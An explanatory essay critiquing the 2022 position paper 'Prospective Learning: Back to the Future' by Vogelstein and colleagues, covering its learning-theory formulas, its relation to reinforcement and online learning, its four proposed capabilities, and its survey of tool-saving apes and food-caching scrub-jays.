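# "Prospective Learning: Back to the Future": the 2022 Position Paper by Joshua Vogelstein and Colleagues

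## The paper and its case against learning from a fixed distribution

Prospective learning is learning aimed at a future that differs from the past in partly predictable ways. *Prospective Learning: Back to the Future* (Future Learning Collective, 2022) proposed it as a replacement for the usual view of learning, in which a brain or a computer program learns from experience to handle more experience of the same kind. The position paper consists of an argument, a survey of animal behaviour and some equations, with no new experiments or theorems.

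The Collective has 63 members, 40 of them at Johns Hopkins University and the rest at eleven other institutions. Three are corresponding authors: Joshua Vogelstein of Johns Hopkins, Timothy Verstynen of Carnegie Mellon University and Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania. They and Leyla Isik, also of Johns Hopkins, led a planning project for a possible AI research institute, funded by the US National Science Foundation. Grantome, a website that copies public grant records, lists the award at $500,000, from October 2020 to September 2022. Microsoft Research and DARPA, the US military's research agency, also supported the paper.

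*Penn, Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins to Develop New Turing Tests* (Lerner, 2021) announced the project a year before the paper came out. In it, Kording already listed four advantages that animals have over AI systems: animals do not start as blank slates, do not forget old things when they learn new ones, are curious, and understand the world through cause and effect. These became the paper's four "capabilities". Vogelstein and colleagues had this list before they looked for a theory of learning to fit it, and some of their complaints about existing theory read as if they were chosen to suit the list.

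Two different texts share the main title "Prospective Learning". Version 1 dates from 19 January 2022. In July 2023 the Collective replaced it with version 2, a shorter and largely different paper.

### One distribution, used twice

A child who is shown pictures of objects with their names learns to name other pictures of the same objects. In version 1 of the paper, Vogelstein and colleagues call this retrospective learning. They think that research on both brains and machines has treated it as all there is to learning, and that the problems that matter most to an animal or a machine are often new ones. Their examples from AI are a self-driving car whose vision system learned in cities and then missed a tractor trailer crossing a country road, and medical diagnosis systems used on kinds of patients who are scarce in their data. They concede that learning that works in every possible future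 would be intractable, and assume instead that the world changes "somewhat predictably", as when rain replaces sun or a driver moves to a country where traffic keeps left.

To say what is wrong with the usual theory they first write it down. A *hypothesis*, h, is the rule a learner currently uses to turn an input X into a prediction or action. The *learner* is the procedure that produced h from past data. The *loss*, ℓ(h(X), Y), is the penalty when the hypothesis answers h(X) and the correct output was Y. The *distribution*, P, is the set of probabilities with which inputs and their correct outputs occur. The *risk* of a hypothesis is then its average loss on new data:

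R(h) = ∫ ℓ(h(X), Y) dP

The risk is the penalty for each possible pair of input and output, multiplied by the pair's probability and summed over all pairs. The lowest risk that any learner could reach is the *Bayes risk*, which is often above zero because the world is noisy.

So far the formula contains no training data. The contested assumption comes in when the learner has to choose h. It cannot compute R(h), since P is unknown, so it falls back on n past examples. The standard recipe, *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), is to choose the hypothesis with the smallest average loss on those examples. That average is a good stand-in for the risk if every example, past and future, comes separately from the same unchanging distribution. Statisticians call such data *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d. Version 1 has a second integral that makes the assumption visible, by also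 averaging over all the training sets the learner might have received:

E_classical = ∫ [ ∫ ℓ(h(X), Y) dP ] dPⁿ

The inner integral is over new data and the outer one is over past data, and both use the same distribution P. Much of classical learning theory depends on P being the same in both, including the guarantee that a learner with enough examples gets close to the best hypothesis available to it.

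The obvious repair is to let the two distributions differ. Researchers call this out-of-distribution learning, and its risk is

E_OOD = ∫ [ ∫ ℓ_test(h(X), Y) dP_test ] dP_train

The Collective accepts this as a real generalization and builds on it, but argues for four reasons that a learner could do well by this standard and still be retrospective.

The first complaint is that the formula has no time in it. P_train and P_test are two distributions, neither earlier than the other, so a learner has no reason to retain anything and could overwrite all it knew. This is the best of the four complaints, because the formula really does lack a time variable. *Prospective Learning* proposes making the future distribution depend on the past one. It concedes in a footnote that a learner with unlimited storage could keep every example and retrain from scratch whenever new data arrived, so forgetting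 is a problem only for learners short of space or computing time.

The second concerns constraints, the built-in assumptions that make a learner favour some hypotheses over others. Designers usually choose them to help with the current problem, and the authors want constraints that also favour hypotheses useful for related problems later. This is a fair criticism of practice but hardly of the formula, since the authors themselves later say that better constraints only narrow the search and leave the quantity to be minimized unchanged.

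The last two complaints, that the formula leaves out curiosity and causality, both arise because nothing the learner does in E_OOD affects which examples it gets. The learner therefore cannot seek out information that might be useful later, or find out what an action would cause, as opposed to which things tend to occur together. Both complaints are correct, and they are the ones that the field of reinforcement learning addresses most.

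In the out-of-distribution setup, Vogelstein and colleagues allow the inputs to include "task identifiers or other side information", and the date counts as side information.

### A coin that changes at every step

*Prospective Learning: Learning for a Dynamic Future* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by members of the same group, illustrates the problem with learning from a fixed distribution using a coin that shows 1 with probability 0.2 at odd steps and 0.8 at even steps. The learner must predict each outcome, but its input is a constant that carries no information.

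A learner that always answers 0 is wrong 20% of the time at odd steps and 80% at even steps, so it errs half the time overall. Always answering 1 swaps the two rates and gives the same overall error, and choosing randomly between 0 and 1 with any fixed probabilities also gives an error rate of one half. Repeating the previous outcome is worse than guessing, because it is right only when two successive outcomes agree, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

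| Rule | Error at odd steps | Error at even steps | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Always 1 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Repeat the previous outcome | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 0 at odd steps, 1 at even steps | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The alternating rule reaches the Bayes risk of 20%. A learner that ignores time stays at chance however much data it gets, because its estimate of how often 1 comes up approaches one half. The same procedure would reach 20% on a coin that stayed at 0.2. De Silva and colleagues also tested learners with less built-in information about the pattern. One lacked the information that the odd and even probabilities mirror each other, and another lacked the information that the coin changes at every step. Both still reached 20%, but more slowly.

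Learning fails in this example because the input omits the time. If the useless constant input is replaced with one bit indicating whether the step is odd or even, a single unchanging hypothesis ("odd: 0, even: 1") errs 20% of the time, and plain ERM will find it. The data are i.i.d. within the odd steps and within the even steps, so the old guarantees hold for each half, and the example does not refute classical theory. De Silva and colleagues acknowledge this. Their method, *prospective ERM*, is in practice ordinary ERM with time as a second input, and for a process that repeats every T steps it amounts to solving T separate ordinary problems.

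That weakens the argument considerably, but not completely. Suppose the learner gets the step number instead of its parity. After training on steps 1 to 1,000, it has to predict for step 1,001, which is outside the training distribution, so the classical guarantee does not apply. Parity works because it turns every future step into a kind the learner has already seen, but choosing parity assumes a cycle of two. In *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025) found that the best way to represent time depended on the task. Neural networks given time as sine and cosine waves did best on a task that alternated. Networks given powers of time (t, t², t³ and so on) did best on a task that drifted steadily, but did poorly on the alternating task.

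So classical theory still applies to a changing world if someone can describe that world in a way that keeps something fixed, but it provides no method for finding such a description. The Collective would class this as a problem of prospective constraints, and its complaint about constraints is stronger here than it was against the formula.

### Is this only reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The standard model is the *Markov decision process*. At each step, the world is in some state and the agent takes an action. The probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. In the partially observable version, the agent gets only clues about the state. The agent looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed, that earns the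 most total reward over future steps, with later rewards usually counting for less.

All of this already concerns the future, and it includes the actions and consequences that E_OOD leaves out. Vogelstein and colleagues anticipate this objection in version 1. They admit that their diagram of a prospective learner resembles a partially observable decision process, and they give two replies. First, by "future" they mean a possibly distant time when everything may have changed, including the rewards, the rules of the world, and the kinds of input and output available to the learner. An algorithm for an unchanging decision process would fail there. Second, reinforcement learning starts from a reward that someone has specified, and the agent trains on it repeatedly, while a prospective learner must pick up skills now for tasks whose rewards are not usually known in advance. As evidence, they cite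 game-playing programs that outperform people on the games they trained on but transfer very badly to others, even to games with similar rules.

The evidence about games counts against the algorithms of the time more than against the reinforcement learning framework. Vogelstein and colleagues also list several branches of reinforcement learning (continual, hierarchical, causal, and exploration without rewards) as work on similar problems. They contrast prospective learning with the textbook case of one task in one stable world, which many reinforcement learning researchers had already moved beyond.

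Kording later returned to the subject in *Prospective Learning: Anticipating a Changing Future*, an undated essay written after the 2024 paper, which describes a rat in a maze. In the standard model, the layout, the water and the predators obey rules that never change. In Kording's version, a drought may come, or predators may grow more common with the season, so the rules at time t (θₜ) and the costs of the rat's actions (cₜ) change with probabilities that depend on their current values. He argues that one fixed policy is then no longer enough, and that the rat must plan a sequence of policies, one for each future step.

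Kording concedes that a decision process whose rules change according to another decision process can be rewritten as a single process with a larger set of states. He keeps the two levels because separating the fast changes from the slow ones helps him think about them.

He gives this point one sentence, but it deserves more. If the state includes whether there is a drought, the start of a drought is an ordinary transition. The rat then doesn't need a sequence of policies either, because one fixed policy that responds to signs of drought, or counts the days, will send it down different paths in different seasons. The policy in Kording's description of the standard model already takes the whole history of observations as its input, and the length of that history gives the time. This is the parity trick on a larger scale. Even version 1's harder cases, with new kinds of input and rewards not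 yet stated, fit into one process if the set of states is big enough and someone assigns probabilities to what might come.

The rewritten problem is still hard to learn, because the enlarged process has states that the rat meets once in its life or never, and standard methods depend on many repetitions, often with the world reset after each. De Silva and colleagues stress that a prospective learner gets one run with no resets, while noting that others had begun to study reinforcement learning under the same restriction. A toy experiment in *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control* (Bai, Acharyya and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of the difficulty. Programs foraged along a track of seven cells on which food appeared alternately at two places. Three standard reinforcement learning algorithms reached the best possible performance only when they had time as an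 input, and even then they were orders of magnitude slower than the paper's own method. That method also looks several steps ahead using learned predictions of reward, which the other three do not, so some of its speed probably comes from planning, which reinforcement learning could use too.

### Does "retrospective" describe the rest of the field?

"Retrospective" is a fair description of ordinary supervised learning on i.i.d. data, except that the risk R(h) has always been an average over data not yet seen. In version 1, the authors quote the statistician Ronald Fisher's description of statistics as the study of methods for reducing data, and infer that he founded the subject to describe the past and not to predict. One sentence is weak evidence for that, and the theory they go on to criticize is a theory of prediction.

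The label is much harder to defend for online learning, in which examples arrive one at a time and the learner must answer before seeing each result. Version 1 of "Prospective Learning: Back to the Future" says that online learning, like reinforcement learning, typically assumes slow drift and rules out sudden jumps. This is wrong about the standard theory of online learning. The textbook definition in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) allows the examples to be arbitrary and even adversarial, so they can change suddenly at any time. *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (2010) treats the subject as a repeated game against a "malevolent intelligent nature" and traces it to work by Herbert Robbins in 1950.

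In version 2 the Future Learning Collective dropped that claim, acknowledged that the data in online learning may change arbitrarily, and kept the label on a different ground. Since no learner can promise a low loss against an adversary, the field measures *regret*. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) defines it, for a learner that makes choices xₜ and a competitor that sticks to one choice u, as

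Regret(u) = Σ ℓₜ(xₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(u)

Regret typically compares a learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight, and the complaint is that this standard looks backward. In the coin example, the best fixed guess errs about 500 times over 1,000 steps. A learner that always answers 0 therefore scores very well, with almost no regret per step, while making two and a half times as many mistakes as it needs to. The Collective also tested two popular online methods, neither of which had the time as an input, on a pair of tasks with opposite labels. The tasks switched every 500 steps. The error of one method, online gradient descent, rose sharply at every switch. The other, which picks whatever has worked best on average so far, learned the first task and failed on the second.

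But the theorist chooses the competitors. If the theorist adds the two alternating rules to the competitors for the coin, a learner can have small regret only if its error rate falls to about 20%. Online learning theorists had gone further a decade before version 1. *Online Learning with Predictable Sequences* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2012) gave algorithms that do better when the data follow a known "predictable process" and keep the usual worst-case guarantee when they do not. It extended the method to learning which of several such processes is at work while making predictions, and suggested stock prices and time series as applications. This work does not seem retrospective, and the term fits online learning as a field less well than it fits the common practice of leaving the date out of the data and comparing learners only with fixed rules.

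Forecasting is an even clearer case, since it consists of predicting a changing series. When De Silva and colleagues compared prospective learning with related fields in 2024, they noted that in forecasting, as in their own framework, the best hypothesis may be different at every time step. The main difference they found was that a forecaster usually decides in advance how far ahead to predict.

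## The four capabilities the paper asks for

The Future Learning Collective wants a learner to do more than forecast. An animal also has to keep skills it will need again, learn things before it needs them, and work out what its own actions will do. Version 1 therefore builds prospective learning from four capabilities: continual learning, constraints, curiosity and causal estimation. Each was already a research field in AI, and the Collective wanted a way to solve all four together.

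### Continual learning

Vogelstein and colleagues define continual learning as acquiring new skills in sequence while keeping, and preferably improving, old ones that are still useful. They expect a skill that was useful once to be useful again, so a learner that keeps its skills should outperform one that has to relearn them.

Neural networks are bad at retaining old knowledge while learning new tasks. They store what they learn in one shared set of weights, and training on a new task changes weights that the old task relied on. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes the result as rapid and drastic loss of earlier knowledge. The loss is rarely so sudden in today's large models. *Thomson* (2026) describes a gradual loss of particular abilities, which is harder to detect.

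Keeping old skills is only the minimum. In version 1's example, a musician who is learning Mozart and then practises arpeggios will play Mozart better (*backward transfer*) and will later find Bach easier too (*forward transfer*). Researchers can measure both from a grid of test scores. Let R(i, k) be a learner's accuracy on task k after it has trained on the first i tasks. For K tasks, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) has these definitions:

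Backward transfer = average of R(K, k) − R(k, k) over tasks 1 to K−1

Forward transfer = average of R(k−1, k) − R(0, k) over tasks 2 to K

Backward transfer compares the final score on each old task with the score right after learning it, so a negative number means forgetting. Forward transfer compares the score on a task just before training on it with the original model's score on that task.

The Collective's proposal to make the future distribution depend on the past gives the learner a reason to remember. As a formula it is

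E_continual = ∫ [ ∫ ℓ_future(h(X), Y) dP_future|past ] dP_past

Here P_future|past is the distribution of future data given what has already happened. If the past carries information about the future, a learner that discards that information will do worse on this measure. Remembering something improves the result only if it helps with future data, which seems right, since some of what a learner knows will go out of date.

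The Collective concedes in a footnote that a learner can store all its data and retrain. In *Forget Forgetting*, Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) come close to testing how much of the problem would then remain. They note that storing a terabyte costs less than $25 a month, while a machine with eight A100 GPUs, the chips used for training, can cost over $30 an hour. Yet many benchmarks let a learner keep only about 20 old examples per category, roughly 4% of the data. When Cho and colleagues relaxed that limit, forgetting fell substantially, and mixing stored examples into the new training data beat more elaborate methods at lower cost. But the more old data they mixed in, the worse the networks learned new tasks. Resetting the weights before each task fixed this, but that is close to retraining from scratch and uses up the computing time that continual learning is supposed to save.

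So the footnote is right, and much of the research on forgetting studied a shortage of storage, when most real systems are short of computing time instead. Storing everything also doesn't help when old data are misleading. A learner that ignores time and retrains on every past toss of the alternating coin will still be wrong half the time.

Language models can also learn while in use without changing their weights, by keeping notes or a record of what happened. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) gave models sequences of related problems, such as 40 questions about a database with obscure naming conventions, and compared their scores with and without memory of the earlier problems. The best system, which kept the whole history in its input, achieved 25.4% of the improvement available to it. Systems with purpose-built memories did worse.

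Progress since then has been fast. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models play an obscure board game repeatedly and take notes. In July 2026, the benefit of practice was either indistinguishable from zero or negative. By October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 5 more of the game's 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained 2 to 3. The models did learn from experience, but only in one game, and Epoch AI did not check whether they lost any older skills.

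### Constraints and the no-free-lunch theorem

Vogelstein and colleagues distinguish *statistical* constraints, which reduce the data a learner needs, from *computational* ones, which limit its memory and computing time. Their best-known example from AI is convolution, in which a network checks every position in an image for the same small patterns, so it doesn't have to relearn what an edge looks like at each one. A *prospective* constraint also helps with later problems, and their main candidate is to represent things as parts that the learner can recombine. For example, a learner that has stored "red" and "cube" separately can recognise the first red cube it sees.

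A small example shows why a learner needs constraints. Suppose the inputs are the eight possible strings of three binary digits, and the learner has seen the correct answer (0 or 1) for six of them. Each time, the answer was the same as the first digit. The answers for the other two strings could still be any of four combinations, all of which fit the data. A learner with no preference among them has no basis for a prediction.

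The mathematician David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this. If every possible table of answers is given equal weight, all learners have the same average error on inputs they have not seen. In the example, a learner that expects the first-digit rule to continue is wrong 50% of the time on average, and so is one that expects the opposite.

The Collective infers that nobody can hope for "a general 'strong AI' that solves all problems efficiently". This is true but has almost no bearing on AI, because "all problems" includes an enormous number that nobody will ever face. For example, there are 1,048,576 strings of 20 binary digits, and so 2^1,048,576 possible tables that give a yes-or-no answer for each string. Fewer than 2^1,001 of those tables can be described in 1,000 bits or less in any given language. Nearly all the rest are noise, in which the answers already seen don't help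 to predict the others, and they dominate the theorem's average.

The problems that people and animals face are not a uniform sample of all tables. The Collective's own assumption that the world changes "somewhat predictably" rules that out. A learner could be excellent at all of these problems and hopeless at the others without contradicting the theorem, and most people would call that learner general.

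Version 1 also relies on an older theorem that, for any learner and any number of examples, some distribution exists on which the learner does badly until it has seen more. This doesn't imply the no-free-lunch theorem on its own, although the Collective says it does, because every learner could do badly on some problem while one learner still beat another on average. Both theorems support the conclusion that a learner needs some constraints, but neither establishes how narrow those constraints have to be, which the case against general AI depends on.

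The experiments in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* illustrate the modest conclusion. Researchers from UC Berkeley and elsewhere used eight different methods to update a small language model, Qwen3-8B, in stages. One method, self-distillation, pulls the model towards its previous answers, which builds in the assumption that little has changed. This helped when the model had to predict from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise over the next 30 days, a task with a weak signal and a lot of noise. Accuracy on future years reached about 62%, against roughly 50% for the original model, though by then there were hardly any future years left to test on.

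The same method did badly when individual facts changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. The model's score on facts that had *not* changed fell from about 0.30 to about 0.15, where 1 is perfect. A method that rewrote the model's instructions picked up the new facts best, but its accuracy on future years fell in the share-price task. No method handled every kind of change, and the value of a constraint depended on the kind of change. Larger models may behave differently.

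### Curiosity

Version 1 describes curiosity as the learner's choice, at each moment, between reward now (R) and information relevant to the future (E). The learner needs such information because if it only pursues rewards it already knows about, it will not find out what else is possible or notice that old rewards have gone.

It is hard to decide which information is "relevant". The Collective describes E as the value of the unknown, added up over possible futures, but admits that this is difficult to evaluate and offers no formula. A screen of random static constantly supplies new information, none of it useful, so a learner needs some way to tell useful information from merely new information before it knows its future tasks. The Collective answers that some kinds of knowledge, such as cause and effect or the layout of a place, are likely to be useful whatever happens. This is plausible,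 but it means that curiosity depends on the learner already having good constraints.

Vogelstein and colleagues support their argument for curiosity with research on *active learning*, in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about. They state that a task that takes a passive learner n examples takes an active learner only ln n (the natural logarithm of n).

The standard illustration is a row of 1,000 points. All points to the left of an unknown boundary have the label 0, and all points to the right have the label 1. An active learner asks for the label of the middle point, discards the half that can't contain the boundary, and repeats. There are 1,001 possible boundaries and 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so ten questions are enough. (The exact count uses logarithms to base 2, and ln n is right up to a constant factor.) A passive learner that receives points at random has to wait until it has seen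 the two points next to the boundary, which takes about 1,500 draws on average.

This gain is real, but it depends on conditions that the Collective leaves out:

- Each question has to split the remaining possibilities fairly evenly. If exactly one of the 1,000 points has the label 1, and it could be anywhere, each wrong guess eliminates a single point. The learner may need 999 questions, and choosing them cleverly doesn't help.
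- The answers have to be reliable, or at least repeatable. If each answer is wrong one time in ten at random, the learner can ask several times and still finish quickly. If repeating a question brings the same wrong answer, or if the answers approach coin flips near the switch, the advantage shrinks and may vanish.
- The switch has to stay where it is. If it moves during the search, it may end up in a half that the learner has already discarded.

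The last condition fits poorly with a paper about changing worlds. The ln n result concerns a known task with a fixed answer, so it is retrospective in the Collective's own terms. It gives good reason to let learners choose their data, but it doesn't show that exploring for unknown future tasks brings a comparable gain.

AI systems are now very good at choosing their own data when the task is known. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding model, kept the same throughout, ran them on a single GPU for up to 40 hours of computing time. Each model was compared with the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts working under the same limits. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15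 to 4.37), meaning that it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. In 2023 the figure for GPT-4 was 0.03.

These problems came with a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. They also did not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving, which is closer to what the Collective means by curiosity. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested something similar. It showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their preferences with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time.

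### Causal estimation

Causal estimation is learning what effects an action would have. The Collective uses rain and wet grass to explain how this differs from ordinary prediction. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and the grass is wet on every rainy day and also, because of a sprinkler, on 10% of dry days. The grass is then wet on 28% of days, and the chance that it has rained, given wet grass, is 20/28, or 71%. But hosing the lawn does not make rain more likely. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses the *do-operator* to mark this distinction. P(rain | wet), the chance of rain on days when someone finds the grass wet, is 71%, while P(rain | do(wet)), the chance of rain when someone makes it wet, is still 20%. Data on rain and wet grass alone are not enough to determine which causes the other.

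Now suppose the learner moves to a desert where it rains on 2% of days and the sprinkler works as before.

| | Rainy town | Desert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of wet grass, given rain | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of rain, given wet grass | 71% | 17% |
| Chance of rain after someone hoses the grass | 20% | 2% |

The mechanism, that rain wets grass, is the same in both places. But the inference from wet grass to rain depended on how common rain was, so it goes badly wrong after the move. This is why the Collective thinks a learner facing a changed world should know mechanisms as well as correlations.

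Vogelstein and colleagues overstate their case, though, when they write that causal mechanisms are inherently consistent across environments. A mechanism may change, for example if someone reprograms the sprinkler or covers the lawn. Elsewhere in version 1, they describe the world as changing because some of its mechanisms change, as when drivers switch to the left side of the road. Their example of COVID treatments is more careful: a treatment should work on new variants insofar as it acts on a part of the disease that stays the same, but the learner has to find out which part that is. A safer claim would be that most changes alter a few mechanisms and leave the others alone, so a learner who knows them separately has less to relearn.

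The Collective is right that acting helps a learner here. Someone who waters the lawn on randomly chosen days will learn how watering affects the grass, even though other things affect it too. This only works for things the learner can control, so it wouldn't work for rain.

Jaffe and Sherburn give some indication of how well AI predicts the effects of actions. They showed models descriptions of 1,173 planned experiments, along with earlier results from the same runs, and asked for the score each experiment would produce. The models have closed about half the gap between the error from simply repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. This isn't a clean test of causal understanding, because extrapolating from earlier scores also improves the predictions. A weakness in the models' own experiments bears more directly on causal understanding. Claude Fable 5.1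 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it often had little basis for telling whether an improvement came from its change or from luck. The strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that.

### The combined objective

The Collective puts the pieces together in one optimization problem. The learner g stays fixed and turns the current hypothesis and the latest experience into a new hypothesis, which should solve

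minimise E′(do(h), n, P), subject to g ∈ G′, h ∈ H′ and P ∈ 𝒫′

where

E′(do(h), n, P) = ∫ [ ∫ ℓ_future(do(h(X)), Y) dP_future|past ] dP_past

Here do(h(X)) means the learner takes the action its hypothesis recommends, and ℓ_future is the penalty under the rules that apply at that later time. The inner integral averages the penalty over possible futures, given the past. The outer integral averages over the pasts a learner might have had after n experiences, which matters more for designing or evolving learners than for an individual learner with only one past. G′ and H′ are the constrained sets of learners and hypotheses. 𝒫′ is the set of worlds considered possible, for instance those in which the future depends on the past through causal mechanisms. The learner can't choose its world, so this last condition only makes sense as an assumption, not as something to minimize over.

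The conditional distribution therefore represents continual learning, and the three restricted sets represent constraints. The formula represents causality only weakly. In Pearl's notation, the do-operator belongs inside the probabilities, as in P(Y | do(h(X))), because an action changes what happens next. Version 1 puts it inside the loss, and the distribution of outcomes, as written, doesn't depend on the action, so taken literally, do(h(X)) gives the same number as h(X). Vogelstein and colleagues mention earlier that P also stands for the causal graph, the diagram of what affects what, so their intention is clear enough, but the equation doesn't express it.

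The combined objective leaves out curiosity altogether. It omits the information term E, which appears in the text and in the Collective's summary table, and it doesn't reward curiosity implicitly either. It could have done so if the learner's actions determined which data it received and the objective added up losses over time, because a learner might then accept a loss today to gain information that prevents larger losses later. But in E′ the distribution of past data does not depend on the learner's actions, so exploring has no benefit. The Collective found the same fault in the out-of-distribution formula.

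### Are all four necessary?

Version 1 calls the four capabilities "necessary for prospective learning", but gives no proof and no experiment that removes one capability to see what fails. The alternating coin is a counterexample to the claim as stated. A learner that tells odd steps from even ones needs no curiosity, because its guesses don't affect what it sees, and no causal knowledge, because it never acts on the coin.

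Only constraints are supported by a general argument, which is that finite data are always consistent with more than one prediction about unseen cases. Continual learning is necessary when retraining from scratch is impractical. Causal estimation and curiosity become important when the learner acts. Some of those problems require experiments, because a hidden common cause can produce the same correlations as a direct effect, and passive observation can't distinguish the two.

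The claim that the four capabilities are often useful would have been easier to defend, and the group has moved in that direction. Version 2 drops the list, and Kording's later essay describes continual learning and curiosity as related research that prospective learning builds on or complements.

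## The evidence from animals

Version 1 surveys animals that seem to have the four capabilities, although the Future Learning Collective had no proof that a learner needs all four. The survey has four main cases. Apes carry tools for later use. Western scrub-jays, which hide food and come back for it, adjust where they hide it depending on what is likely to happen to it. Bees learn which unfamiliar flowers hold nectar. Octopuses learn to pick out a new object by watching another octopus do it.

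The survey describes each case in a few sentences and reports hardly any results. Researchers have argued most about the apes and the jays, and the survey misdescribes the experiments on both.

### Apes that keep tools for later

The Collective writes that bonobos and orangutans learn socially to build tools for termite fishing, then carry them for future use. The experiment it cites did not involve termites, and the apes neither built the tools nor learned about them from other apes. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call, who described it in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), first taught each ape to release grapes from a container by pushing a plastic pipe into it. They then blocked the container and let the ape choose among the pipe and three useless objects. After five minutes they moved the ape to a waiting room and removed whatever it had left behind. An hour later they unblocked the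 container and let the ape back in. It could get the grapes only if it had taken the pipe to the waiting room and brought it back.

Six apes had 16 attempts each and succeeded 7 times on average, with individual results ranging from 2 to 15, according to Science News' *Mental Leap*. Choosing one of the four objects at random would give about 4 successes. The best orangutan and the best bonobo then repeated the test with a 14-hour delay, and the bonobo, Kuno, succeeded in 8 of 12 attempts, according to Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead*. The nearest thing to toolmaking came when one orangutan brought back the wrong object by mistake and reshaped it until it worked.

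Daniel Povinelli, who studied ape cognition at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, told Science News that the apes might not have been thinking about the future. They had used the pipe to get grapes and had no experience with the other objects, so they may just have learned to value the pipe. Most of them also didn't bring it back consistently until halfway through the experiment, as one would expect if they were still learning.

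Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, turned this objection into a computer model. Associative learning is learning which objects and actions tend to lead to reward. Lind's simulated ape stores v, the value of doing a certain thing with an object, and w, the value of the object itself. It updates both after each step:

Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of whatever the step leads to, w′ is the value that thing has acquired through experience, and α is the speed of learning. Lind set α to 0.2 and the value of food to 6. Suppose the container and the pipe start with no acquired value. The first time the ape gets the grapes, the container's value rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The next time, picking up the pipe leads to a container worth 1.2, so the pipe's value rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. The pipe's value keeps rising with practice, so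 the ape comes to want the pipe without imagining anything.

The simulated apes chose the right tool more often than chance and improved during the first tests, much as the real ones did. A simpler version without w failed, because picking up a pipe brings no immediate food. The model fit worst on a control test that Mulcahy and Call had designed to rule out mere association. In that test, four new apes could earn a reward by bringing back a hook they didn't have to use. Two never brought it and the others seldom did, although all four had learned to get food with it. Lind replies that the connection between hook and reward was unclear to these apes. That may be right, but the model had predicted they would do better.

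Lind's model is a problem for the Collective because it is a small reinforcement learner, and the Collective presents prospective learning as something that standard reinforcement learning lacks. The test also used the same tool, container and reward as the training, and differed only in the delay. An ape that expected the future to be exactly like the past would pass, as long as it had a good memory and didn't lose the tool. Many apes did lose their tools, and according to *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use*, critics see the apes' failure to secure the tools or hide them from competitors as evidence against foresight.

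A later experiment is better evidence and much closer to what version 1 describes. Bräuer and Call (2015), in *Apes Produce Tools for Future Use*, gave 25 apes wooden boards that were useless until the apes split them into sticks. An ape could use each stick only once, to push one grape out of one of eight tubes. The apes had eight minutes to prepare before the tubes opened, then at most two minutes to use the sticks. They made sticks in advance mainly when they would need them, which is hard to explain if apes just pick up objects that look useful. But when they needed eight sticks, they prepared fewer than two per trial on average and made more once the tubes were open. The apes could also see the grapes while they prepared, so the sight of them may have triggered a habit from training.

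### Jays that move their food

The survey's most striking claim about scrub-jays is that a jay caught stealing from another bird's store will later hide the stolen food again in private. No jay was caught stealing in the 2001 experiment that the Collective cites for this. Researchers gave 21 hand-raised jays wax worms to hide in a tray of sand, sometimes with another jay looking on and sometimes with that jay's view blocked. Three hours later, each bird could dig up its own worms in private and eat them or hide them again. The birds were in three groups of seven, based on what they had done in an earlier experiment.

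| Earlier experience | Share of recovered worms hidden again, after hiding them in view | After hiding them in private |
|---|---|---|
| Watched other birds hide food, then stole it (first test) | 44% | 6% |
| Same birds (second test) | 28% | 8% |
| Stole food without having watched | 44% | 9% |
| Watched but never stole | 10% | 6% |

So the jays that move their own food are ones that have stolen before, and they mostly move it to new places. This is more interesting than the version in the survey, because the birds seem to have used their own experience as thieves to guard against theft. They also remembered which food was at risk. When they filled one tray while being watched and another in private straight afterwards, they re-hid 45% of the worms they recovered from the first tray but only 4% of those from the second.

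Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk proposed an explanation that requires less intelligence in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’* (2012). They built a "virtual bird" that hides more food when it is stressed, and assumed that onlookers and missing food both cause stress. The virtual bird also makes more memory errors after hiding food in front of onlookers, so it fails to find some of that food, becomes stressed and starts moving its food to new hiding places.

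Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested this on eight jays. The birds filled a single tray in two sessions, one in view and one in private, with the peanuts marked by session. They again preferred to move what they had hidden in view, although the other peanuts were just as near. In a second experiment, Thom and Clayton secretly removed every peanut a bird had stored, an average of about 14, and then offered it more. The birds stored no more than they did after finding a tray that had never held food, but they avoided the robbed tray.

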